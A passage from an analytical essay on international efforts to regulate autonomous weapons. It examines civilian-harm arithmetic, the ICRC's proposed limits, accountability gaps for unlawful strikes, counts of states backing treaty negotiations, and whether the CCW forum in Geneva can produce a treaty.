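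Their commanders decide whether they get that time, and can instead use it to cut staff or attack more targets. For example, if 20 people working twelve-hour shifts had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With a staff of 2,000, each would get 24 hours. These numbers combine the size of the exercise cell with the pace of the first day in Iran, so they do not describe how the Pentagon staffed the campaign.

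Fourteen minutes may be enough to review a target like a missile launcher in the desert. But in Minab, studying the same old map more closely would not have helped. A reviewer would have had to find newer images or ask someone who knew the town.

Several experts doubt that reviewers will take such steps. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. Marijan expects human judgement to become more procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that routine use of AI may sacrifice human consideration for speed.

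These warnings are plausible, but they are not measurements. Researchers could test them by showing participants images that a machine had labelled as targets, including some known to be wrong, and giving them ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes to judge each one. Other participants would judge the same images without the label. If the people who saw the label approved more of the wrong targets, the difference would show how much it had misled them. Comparing the time limits would show how many more mistakes people made when rushed. To resemble Minab, some of the wrong targets would have to look correct on the screen, so that participants could discover the mistake only by seeking other information.

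Negotiators could use results like these to estimate how much protection a person who approves each target would provide. The results would be less informative about a fully autonomous weapon, because nobody reviews the individual target and the relevant judgement comes before activation.

### How fewer errors can lead to more deaths

Even if a system makes each strike safer, total deaths can rise because an army carries out more strikes. In an invented example, an army attacks 100 targets a week, and 10 per cent of its strikes hit the wrong target. After it introduces a new system, the error rate falls to 4 per cent, but the number of strikes rises to 500 a week. On average, each mistaken strike kills four civilians, and every two correct strikes kill one bystander.

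| Invented example | Before the system | With the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes in a week | 100 | 500 |
| Strikes on the wrong target | 10 | 20 |
| Civilians killed in those strikes | 40 | 80 |
| Bystanders killed in correct strikes | 45 | 240 |
| **Total civilian deaths** | **85** | **320** |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Each strike now kills about 25 per cent fewer civilians on average, but almost four times as many civilians die in a week. At these rates, total deaths rise if the army increases its strikes by more than about a third. Most of the additional deaths come from correct strikes, so better target recognition would not prevent them.

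The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the war ends once the army has carried out 500 strikes, whichever method it uses. The old method takes five weeks and kills 425 civilians, while the new system takes one week and kills 320. The system then saves 105 lives, and possibly more if a shorter war means less hunger and disease.

The effect on civilian deaths depends on whether faster targeting shortens a war or gives an army more things to attack. Maven may do the second, since Klare reports that it can review damage after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. But an army doesn't have to attack everything on a longer list, and weapons stocks, commanders' orders and the aims of the war also limit the number of strikes.

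This problem affects both Human Rights Watch's argument and its opponents'. A government cannot show that autonomous weapons save lives just by showing that they are more precise. But making the weapons more reliable would mainly reduce mistaken strikes, which cause only a quarter of the deaths under the new system in this example.

### The limits in the ICRC's working paper

The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 gives the clearest explanation of how rules might prevent such deaths. It does not rely on technical reliability alone. It urged states to keep several kinds of limit, which would work on different parts of the problem:

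- **Foreseeable effects:** Commanders may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This is meant to prevent indiscriminate attacks.
- **Testing and technical properties:** States must make sure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets work predictably and reliably. This should reduce the number of attacks on the wrong target.
- **Operational limits:** Restrictions on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation make it less likely that civilians will be present or that circumstances will change before the strike.
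- **Deactivation:** If people can switch the weapon off, they may be able to stop a mistake before it happens again.

The August draft, as Human Rights Watch described it, also limited the number of engagements. Of all the limits, this one most directly addresses an increase in the number of strikes. But limiting how many times one weapon may attack would not prevent an army from launching a thousand weapons.

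Of the limits in the working paper, the September cuts mainly weakened those on testing and technical properties. By the ICRC's reasoning, civilians keep some of the most useful protections. But the organisation wanted states to keep the detailed measures together because human control is less meaningful if a commander cannot rely on the weapon to behave as expected. A limit on area, for example, protects people outside that area only if the weapon stays inside it.

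The ICRC found two more serious gaps in the August draft, before the September cuts. It wanted the text to prohibit weapons that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The first category closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

The ICRC said it was difficult to imagine realistic combat situations in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law. It was concerned not only about civilians but also about soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, whom the law also protects. Near Bakhmut, choosing the area carefully could have kept civilians out of danger but could not have protected a Russian soldier who dropped his rifle. The ICRC also warned that armed groups might acquire or modify anti-personnel weapons. A government's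 own testing rules would do little to prevent that.

The other missing limit would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. A petrol station is not military by nature, though an army may sometimes lawfully attack one because of how the enemy uses it. If the drone used in Zaporizhzhia counted as an autonomous weapon, this limit would therefore have ruled out the attack, however well the drone's software could recognise a propane tank. The August draft already lacked the limit, so restoring everything that states cut in September would not bring it back.

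## Whether weaker rules would mean less accountability

Verity Coyle predicted "less accountability" as well as more civilian harm. Accountability in war can mean that a court punishes a person for a crime or awards compensation to victims, or that a state answers to other states for breaking international law. The argument behind her prediction mostly concerns people and companies, and goes back to a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. *Mind the Gap* argued that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, its users and makers would probably all escape liability.

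The 2015 report covered fewer weapons than the Geneva definition does. It defined "fully autonomous weapons" as those that operate without meaningful human control, and it classed the Phalanx gun as only a precursor. It also excluded systems whose operators review specific targets and can veto strikes. The report's argument therefore applies in full only to weapons that leave people little influence over individual attacks.

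### Why everyone involved might escape liability

A war crime consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A weapon can carry out the act, for example by attacking civilians, but it has no intentions, and international courts generally try only human beings. Prosecutors therefore need a person who meets both conditions.

According to Human Rights Watch, the operator would be directly responsible only if she launched the weapon intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. She would lack that intent if she sent it against soldiers and it attacked civilians in a way she could not foresee. The programmer would usually lack it too, since he may have written the code years earlier without imagining such an attack. The operator and the programmers could also blame each other, since they all gave the weapon instructions.

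Commanders face a further rule, called command responsibility, which punishes superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor has to prove four things, and Human Rights Watch expects difficulties with all of them:

- The subordinate committed a crime. A machine cannot, because it has no guilty state of mind.
- The commander knew of the crime or had reason to know. This requires information alarming enough to justify an inquiry, and before the first unlawful strike there may be none.
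- The commander failed to prevent or punish it. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander had effective control. A lost radio link or a programming error could remove that control.

A soldier who commits a crime can go to prison even if his commander had no warning. But the report argues that an autonomous weapon would create an "accountability-free period" until somebody learned of the danger.

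The first of the four difficulties depends on a questionable comparison between the weapon and a soldier. A missile is equipment, so nobody asks whether it has committed a crime. If an autonomous weapon is also just equipment, the subordinate is the human operator, and her commander can be held responsible for her crimes in the usual way. Human Rights Watch considered this view and replied that it changes little, because the operator probably could not have foreseen the civilian deaths. Most of the criminal-law argument therefore depends on what people can foresee.

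Victims might sue for compensation instead. The report concentrates on the United States because US courts are unusually open to such claims and US companies are among the leaders in autonomous technology. Even there, the government is generally immune from claims over policy decisions, wartime combat and events abroad. Weapons manufacturers share the immunity from claims over combat. A manufacturer also has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not hide a danger it knew about.

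In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. American courts applied these rules and rejected claims against both the US government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon, because the case concerned combat.

Even if manufacturers had no immunity, a claimant would still have to prove a defect. A civilian's death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because humanitarian law permits some incidental civilian deaths. To show that the design was defective, victims would normally need to point to a safer alternative, and there may be no comparable weapon. American courts have not let consumers rely on their ordinary expectations to prove defects even in airbags and cruise control, because the courts considered these products too complicated.

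A government could avoid these problems by paying victims without requiring proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this for weapons, and says that payment alone assigns no blame. It is right about blame but may undervalue the payments, since a family that has lost its main earner might well prefer a prompt payment to a lawsuit it would probably lose.

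### A drone that mistakes a bus for a truck

An invented case shows what the deleted words might have changed. An army sends an autonomous drone to patrol 20 kilometres of road for four hours and attack military trucks. The drone strikes a civilian bus carrying luggage under a green tarpaulin on its roof and kills 14 passengers.

Three weeks earlier, the manufacturer had updated the software so that the drone attacked when it was 75 per cent confident that it had found a truck, instead of 90 per cent. An engineer testing the update noted in a report that the drone sometimes mistook buses for trucks, but nobody told the operator.

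Investigators would have the wreckage, witnesses and the army's own account in any case. What else they could establish would depend heavily on whether the system was traceable and explainable.

| Question | With traceability and explainability | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person choose the bus? | The mission log shows that the operator entered only an area, a time limit and a type of target | The operator may have chosen the bus, or the drone may have missed a real truck nearby |
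| Which software was the drone running? | The version record leads to the update and its lower threshold | Investigators may test a different version and find no fault |
| Why did the drone take the bus for a truck? | Engineers can show that the tarpaulin raised its confidence | Engineers have to guess |
| Had anyone noticed the problem? | Test records lead to the engineer's report and the people who received it | Investigators depend on somebody volunteering the information |

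Only the answer about the tarpaulin requires explainability. The others come from records, so losing "traceable" would probably hurt this investigation more than losing "explainable".

The records would clear the operator, who followed her orders and knew nothing about the buses. They would matter most for the commander. If he had read the engineer's report and still sent the drone down a bus route, a prosecutor could argue that he had reason to know what might happen. Human Rights Watch asked in 2015 whether one robot's mistake would count as a warning about every robot with the same programming. A version record makes that question easier to answer because it identifies the other drones running the faulty update.

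The engineer who lowered the threshold did not mean to kill anyone, so he would probably not be guilty of a war crime. If the manufacturer had deliberately hidden the test report from the government, it would lose the defence that the government had approved its specifications. But an American court could still dismiss the families' claim because the strike took place in combat. Investigators might therefore reconstruct the sequence of mistakes and still find nobody whom a court could punish or order to pay.

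The families' lawyers might never see the records either. A duty to make weapons traceable would not require governments to publish the logs, and Human Rights Watch expected governments to cite state secrecy. Türkiye also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Even the August draft would mainly have helped the army's own investigators and courts with the power to demand evidence.

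Some armies will also keep such records without an international rule, if only to find out why their drones hit the wrong targets. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI that included the words "traceable" and "reliable". Several provisions of its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also resemble those that the Geneva text lost, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. American investigators may therefore have good records of a strike, as long as the Pentagon continues to require them.

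### States, reckless commanders and honest mistakes

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whether a soldier or a machine selects the target. Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be "relatively easy" in principle to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, and says its concern is with individuals and companies. In the bus case, the victims' government would not need to find out which officer or engineer was to blame.

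Accountability would still require proof that the attack broke the law. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction. If it doesn't, the army's test records matter here too, because a mistake is hard to call reasonable when an engineer had warned of it.

Human Rights Watch gives several reasons for holding individuals accountable as well as states. Punishment may deter other people, it recognises that somebody wronged the victims, and it keeps them from blaming a whole nation. Another reason is practical: victims usually depend on their own government to pursue a foreign state, as Iran did after the Vincennes attack. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal responsibility. If an army used the drone against its own citizens in a civil war, there might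 be no other government to take up their case.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that autonomous weapons require new rules that "reach beyond individual human intent". State responsibility already does this to some extent, because it does not require proof that anyone had a criminal purpose. The bigger problem is that victims cannot easily enforce it.

Another objection is that a commander can deserve punishment without foreseeing a particular strike. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court is generally stricter, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

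Error rates could help a prosecutor meet even the stricter test. Suppose the drone in the invented case mistakes 2 per cent of buses for trucks and would see 50 buses a day. On average, it will attack one bus a day. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will attack at least one bus on the first day, and a 95 per cent chance within three days. A commander who knows these figures can hardly claim that an attack on a bus was unforeseeable, even if he cannot predict which bus the drone will hit.

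This weakens the 2015 argument, but only if somebody has measured the error rate and told the commander. The duty to make weapons reliable, which the expert group deleted, would have required that measurement. The command-responsibility standard that Human Rights Watch describes does not require commanders to seek such information until something alarming has reached them. If nobody has to test the weapons, a commander can therefore avoid criminal responsibility by not learning the error rate. This is the strongest link between the September cuts and Coyle's prediction.

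Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, questions the comparison with human soldiers in a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal. The article led to a symposium, where *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) summarised and answered his argument. Heller points out that when a soldier kills civilians by accident, the law usually treats the deaths as a non-criminal accident of war. He sees accidents with autonomous weapons as no different, so he thinks a gap in accountability should worry people only if it is larger than the one that already exists.

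Heller's argument works well for the bus, because a pilot who mistook it for a truck in poor light would probably not be guilty of a crime either. It works less well for a weapon that fires on soldiers with their hands raised. A person who does that usually knows what he is doing, but a machine might do it without anyone having intended or expected it. Autonomous weapons therefore widen the accountability gap mainly when they do things that a human could hardly do innocently. How much they widen it depends on how often that happens and how often courts punish soldiers for the same acts.

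Bo accepts that human warfare already has an accountability gap, but refuses to treat it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare humans with machines. Armies mostly plan to combine the two, so a wrong strike tends to result from several linked errors. In the invented case, the lower threshold, the unread test report and the choice of a road with buses all contributed. Statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, so it is hard to tell whether machines do better.

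She would therefore examine the errors of the whole system, including the people who designed it, and rethink the law on war crimes accordingly. Otherwise, she warns, responsibility may fall on the wrong person. She cites a report in which a source said Israeli staff spent about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender software proposed. Someone who approves a strike that quickly may take the formal blame for a choice that others largely made.

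This answers Heller's comparison better than it answers his underlying point. If nobody acted with a guilty mind, questioning more people will not reveal anyone who is criminally responsible. But questioning more people may uncover a reckless decision that an inquiry into the operator alone would have missed.

### What the final report keeps and what it leaves out

Some of the draft's measures on accountability survived, though Human Rights Watch's dispatch of 7 September left this unclear. Robert in den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the final report contains "measures related to responsibility and accountability", according to the United Nations transcript. He did not describe them further.

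Earlier drafts suggest what the rules on accountability may look like. The rolling text of 18 December 2025 from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026), a statement Jennifer Menninger delivered to the group in March.

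The principle would stop a government from blaming the drone for what happened to the bus. But the December wording made people responsible only "in accordance with applicable international law". If that law does not make the commander or the engineer liable, the principle would not make them liable either.

The surviving requirement that people understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects could be more useful. The December draft's ways to achieve this included tests and proper guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. The army in the invented case did not meet that standard when it failed to tell the operator about the buses. Investigators could criticise that failure without explaining how the software reached its decision.

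Legal reviews can also help afterwards, because they record what officials knew about a weapon when they approved it. The final report keeps a paragraph on them but omits the demand for another review after a substantial modification. The army might therefore have a careful review of the drone's original software but no review of the update that lowered the threshold.

Removing the references to design and development matters for a similar reason. In the bus case, people made the decisive choices before anyone launched the drone. They chose the pictures used to train the software, lowered the threshold, and decided that the tests were good enough. Bo describes how such choices by programmers, and by the workers who label the training data, influence a weapon's later behaviour.

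The December draft called for states to consider responsibility "across the entire life cycle of the weapon system". When In den Bosch summarised the final report, he mentioned the life cycle in connection with measures to reduce risk, not with accountability. If the final report dropped the wider wording, a government could more easily argue that an inquiry should begin with the weapon's launch, and investigators would then come to the operator first.

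The effect on individuals would still be limited. A worker who mislabels a photograph does not commit a war crime under either version of the text. The references to design would mainly have supported demands that ministries and manufacturers document and later explain their choices.

### What a binding rule could add

The August draft would not have bound states or courts, so it could not have made anyone newly liable. Its technical duties would have produced better evidence, but only in armies that chose to follow them. Coyle's prediction therefore depends more on the absence of a binding rule than on the deleted words. Overton (2026) wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* on 22 November that governments had failed to agree on a binding rule after 13 years of UN talks.

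Existing liability would remain under weak rules, but accountability would decline in practice if armies gave autonomous weapons tasks that soldiers perform now, because a machine would replace someone whom a court could punish. In 2015, Human Rights Watch wanted a complete ban to prevent this, and warned that allowing even limited use would lead to crimes for which nobody is held accountable. Its present proposal would instead permit some autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, which should make it easier to identify a responsible person.

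A treaty could oblige states to preserve mission logs, investigate strikes on civilians, give courts access to the records and punish individuals. The CCW's amended protocol on mines already requires penalties for people who violate it in an armed conflict and "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". Copying that clause would do little to hold anyone responsible for the deaths of the passengers on the bus, since nobody killed them wilfully.

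Negotiators could instead make it an offence to field an autonomous weapon knowingly without adequate tests, or after tests revealed a serious danger to civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove what an official knew when approving the weapon, which is easier than proving that somebody foresaw a particular strike. The evidence would come largely from test results and software records, so the offence would work properly only if the treaty also restored the duties on reliability and traceability. Russia and Türkiye oppose any new obligations on these weapons and would probably object to this one too.

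## How many states want negotiations, and on what

In its dispatch of 7 September 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote that "a record number of states", which it put at 76, now supported "negotiations on legally binding rules". That is a fair count of the governments that have said they are ready to negotiate, and it rose quickly. But those governments endorsed a different text from the one adopted in September, and some of them have never explicitly asked for binding rules.

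### From 42 states to 76

The figure comes from Automated Decision Research, which records what governments say in the talks. It counts a state if that state has said, alone or as part of a group, that it supports moving to negotiations based on the expert group's text.

| Date | Occasion | New states | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | Joint statement read by Brazil | 42 | 42 |
| November 2025 | Annual meeting of the convention's parties | 4 | 46 |
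| March 2026 | Expert group session, including a statement by the African Group | 26 | 72 |
| 31 August to 4 September 2026 | Final session, with an updated Brazilian statement | 4 | 76 |

Brazil read the first statement on the last day of the September 2025 session. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) described it as one of the highlights of a week of technical debate. The signatories accepted that the rolling text was still "a work in progress" but thought it was already enough to negotiate from. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

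The working paper that Brazil submitted to the November meeting listed 44 names, two fewer than the 46 that Automated Decision Research counted. Either two of the original signatories left their names off it or two of the newcomers joined too late to be listed.

The biggest increase came in March 2026, when 41 states expressed support, 26 of them for the first time. In the final session, Brazil read an updated statement on behalf of 47 countries, four of them new to the list. The Brazilian-led group had grown by only five in a year. The other 29 states in the total made their statements earlier or outside that group.

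Of the 76 states, 70 are High Contracting Parties, or 55 per cent of the convention's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' August briefing paper, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counted 66 parties in the group before the session, so all four newcomers appear to belong to the convention. A year earlier, the original 42 signatories made up at most a third of the membership.

Human Rights Watch was right that calls for negotiations were growing, although most of the growth came before the session it was writing about. Calling the count a "record" adds little, because it is a running total that started in September 2025, so every new supporter sets a record unless another state withdraws.

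Older figures are hard to compare with the count of 76. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the Geneva talks that there was "widespread support" for a legally binding instrument and a ban. Stop Killer Robots (2022) reported that 70 states joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022. That is nearly as many, but the rolling text did not exist yet. The governments in the newer count accepted a particular document as a starting point, which commits them to more than expressing general concern about the weapons does.

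### When a group speaks for its members

The African Group, made up of the convention's African parties, supported a legally binding instrument at the March 2026 session. At that year's final session, it called the August draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". A week later, Human Rights Watch used almost the same words to describe the shorter final report.

When one delegate reads a statement for a group, Automated Decision Research counts the states behind it as supporters. The African Group's March statement therefore probably accounts for many of the 26 new supporters that month.

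Counting this way makes sense because many governments cannot send experts to Geneva for every session. By the last morning of the final session, only 53 states had spoken in their own name. Even if all 53 supported negotiations, at least 23 of the 76 had not spoken for themselves.

But a group statement is weaker evidence of what each member would accept in a negotiation. If the count includes every member of the African Group, for example, it includes Burundi, a party to the convention. Klare reported that Burundi was one of the five states that opposed the General Assembly resolution on military AI in November 2025. That resolution covered military AI in general, so opposing it doesn't strictly contradict support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But a government that voted against an exchange of views on military AI may not firmly support such a treaty.

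Automated Decision Research, which keeps the count, wants it to rise. It belongs to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded. It is unlikely to have invented supporters, because the joint statements are public UN documents and the governments concerned could object. Its preference matters more for judgement calls, such as whether a vaguely worded speech amounts to support for negotiations.

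Automated Decision Research is also more careful than some who cite it. It specifies which versions of the text the states endorsed and acknowledges that some of those states have not explicitly supported a legal instrument. Human Rights Watch's dispatch mentions neither point. The ICRC, which is not part of the campaign, also wrote in August that "a growing number of states are ready to negotiate", though it may have been referring to the same statements.

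### What the 76 states supported

The 76 states supported versions of the text dated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. Automated Decision Research last updated its total around midday on Friday 4 September, and the expert group adopted its final report that night, so none of these states had endorsed the shortened text when the campaign counted them.

Some of these states probably still thought the weakened text was good enough, as Austria did, but Norway had warned before the last cuts that it would struggle to support anything weaker. The campaign had asked governments in August to make sure the text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened". Human Rights Watch may be right that the final report is a sufficient foundation for negotiations, but the 76 statements are not evidence for that claim.

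Brazil's statements called for negotiations on "an instrument", which under the expert group's mandate could be a treaty or a political declaration. A government could sign such a statement and later argue for a declaration. The dispatch therefore overstates the support when it says that a record number of states support negotiations on "legally binding rules". Its later claim that 76 states support "moving to negotiations" is accurate.

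Figures from the Review Conference suggest that the difference may not matter much in practice. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on binding rules. Support for a treaty evidently survived the September cuts. But this does not mean that support rose from 76 to 98, because the two counts measure different things, and a state can want a treaty without thinking that the September text is the right place to start.

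Brazil's statements also specify negotiations "within the CCW". Stop Killer Robots, however, wrote in August that the exact route was "less important than starting the process itself". Some of the 47 signatories might not join talks outside the CCW, particularly if they signed because it includes the main military powers.

Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that only seven states formally proposed launching negotiations before the Review Conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A small group can agree on a draft more easily, so the short list does not show that other states had stopped supporting negotiations.

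### The 130 states and the missing military powers

Automated Decision Research also lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since its monitoring began. This number has grown too, from more than 100 in January 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

Some of the 76 have not explicitly backed a binding instrument, so they are not among the 130. At least 54 of the 130 have not endorsed the Geneva text as a basis for negotiations. Some of those states do not belong to the convention and may never attend its meetings. Others may want a stronger text or prefer to negotiate under the General Assembly.

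When AFP reported that "nearly 130 countries" had agreed on the September text, it was referring to the convention's 128 parties, which include both supporters and opponents of a treaty. The figure is unrelated to either list, despite the similar number.

Support for a treaty is weaker among the governments that spoke most often in the March 2026 session. Automated Decision Research found that 13 of the 26 most frequent speakers supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. The 130 states, by comparison, are equivalent to about two thirds of the UN's membership.

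The main opponents of a treaty are also among the countries most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. *Solutions*, an advocacy page on autonomous weapons, names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the most notable opponents. Türkiye also opposes a treaty, and neither China nor the United Kingdom called for treaty negotiations in the week after the final report's adoption. In its January 2024 article, Human Rights Watch listed China, India, Israel and Türkiye among the states investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons for use in the air, on land and at sea.

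Some of the supporters have an interest in the technology. France said in September that it was ready to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots says that the Brazilian-led group includes states that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. That makes the group more useful, since a treaty among states that never intended to buy the weapons would change very little. But the 70 parties, though a majority of the convention's members, do not hold most of the members' combined military power. Their support shows that many governments would take part in negotiations, but not that the resulting rules would bind the armies that worry Human Rights Watch most.

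### The appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross

On 25 August 2026, six days before the final session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for new rules. "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", they warned, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They said the expert group's work "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations.

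Guterres and Spoljaric had made a similar appeal in 2023. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes it as urging states to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by the end of 2026. When the two renewed the appeal, four months remained before that deadline and negotiations had not begun.

Their support matters because neither represents the campaign, and the ICRC has particular authority on the law of war. But they have no vote in the CCW, so they do not add to the number of states in favour. They called the text an ideal basis before it was cut, so their praise, like that of the 76 states, applies to the longer version.

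### The votes in New York

Much larger majorities have voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote shows that the cuts in Geneva had not reduced wider interest in the subject, but not all 163 states necessarily want a treaty.

The Assembly first addressed the issue in a 2023 resolution. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, votes on such resolutions before the full Assembly does.

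| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). After the full Assembly's vote in December 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) described support for the resolution as "wide and growing". Support has stayed wide but has grown little since. The full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution with 166 votes in favour and the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Because so many states were already voting yes, these votes could hardly reflect the change seen in the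 Geneva count.

Voting yes was also easier than agreeing to negotiate. The 2023 resolution stressed that the weapons raised urgent concerns and asked for governments' views, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The 2024 resolution set up a new forum for discussion. The November 2025 resolution went further and called on the CCW to complete the set of elements with a view to future negotiations, but it did not start any.

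A government's vote in December 2024 could be a poor guide to its position on a treaty. The United States was not among the three opponents named by the United Nations or the 15 states that abstained. Counting every other state as a supporter of negotiations would therefore mean counting the United States. The abstainers included China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

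A resolution that opened negotiations would probably attract fewer votes. On the day in November 2025 when the general resolution on military AI received 166 votes, the First Committee also voted on one that called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as Klare reported. Governments disagree about nuclear weapons for reasons specific to those weapons, so support might not fall as far for a resolution on autonomous weapons. But the vote shows that states that readily support a discussion of military AI may hesitate when a resolution asks military powers to change what they do.

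## Whether the Geneva forum can produce a treaty

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee passed a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it. Three weeks later, the parties failed to agree to negotiate at the Review Conference in Geneva.

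Four of the five opponents belong to the CCW, where a single objection is enough to stop a proposal, however many governments support it. Governments that are content with existing law can therefore wait, while those that want new law have to keep making concessions until the last objector is satisfied.

The CCW can add a protocol by consensus when the main military powers are willing to let it through. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That statement leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, though the protocol deals mostly with clearing up after the fighting.

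### The Review Conference of 2021

The parties had faced much the same choice at their conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a majority there wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking them. It listed 40 countries that had called for new law, including China, which wanted only a ban on using the weapons.

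The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal received little support. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing humanitarian law applies. The conference settled on asking the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" in ten days of meetings in 2022, if there was money for them.

Smaller states can also use the rule to block proposals. At the same conference, Russia and Cuba blocked Ireland's request for even informal consultations on the protocol on incendiary weapons.

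Steve Goose, then arms director at Human Rights Watch, concluded that "countries need to pursue a different avenue". The strongest reason to try Geneva again in 2026 was that governments had an agreed set of elements, which they had lacked in 2021. The second conference would show whether partial agreement on substance could persuade opponents to start negotiating.

### What a majority can do under Article 8

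Article 8 of the CCW gives supporters a way to start negotiations without consensus. The procedure for a new protocol has five steps:

1. One or more parties send a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who is the convention's depositary, or official keeper. The protocol must concern a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover.
2. The Secretary-General notifies all the parties and asks whether they want a conference.
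3. If a majority agrees, the Secretary-General convenes one. With 128 parties, a majority is 65.
4. All states may take part in the conference, including those outside the convention, and it may agree on a protocol.
5. The protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it.

Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August 2026 in case the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate. Of the 76 states that had backed negotiations, 70 are parties, which is promising but only five more than the 65 needed. A party that never answers the Secretary-General presumably does not count, and signing a joint statement is easier than helping to force a conference on Russia and the United States.

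Adopting a protocol would be harder than convening the conference. Article 8 provides that states adopt an additional protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and the conference that wrote the convention in 1980 adopted it by consensus. On the most natural reading, a single government could therefore block a protocol even if it could not stop the conference from meeting. Stop Killer Robots explained how states could convene the conference, but not how they would adopt a protocol there.

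Supporters could point out that Article 8 does not use the word "consensus" and that a conference normally adopts its own rules of procedure. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference by default adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. Opponents would reply that the CCW's own wording overrides this default, and some parties that want a treaty but value consensus might agree. A government could also argue that autonomy is a feature of many weapons, not a "category" of weapon.

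Article 8 is therefore a fairly reliable way to open negotiations but not to finish them. It could still be useful, because a conference that failed at the last step would leave a negotiated draft that supporters could take to another forum.

### A treaty outside the convention

Before the 2021 conference met, Human Rights Watch (2021) suggested that countries consider negotiating a treaty outside the Geneva forum, through a stand-alone process or the General Assembly. It developed the idea in "An Agenda for Action", a November 2022 report written with Harvard's clinic. Bonnie Docherty was the lead author.

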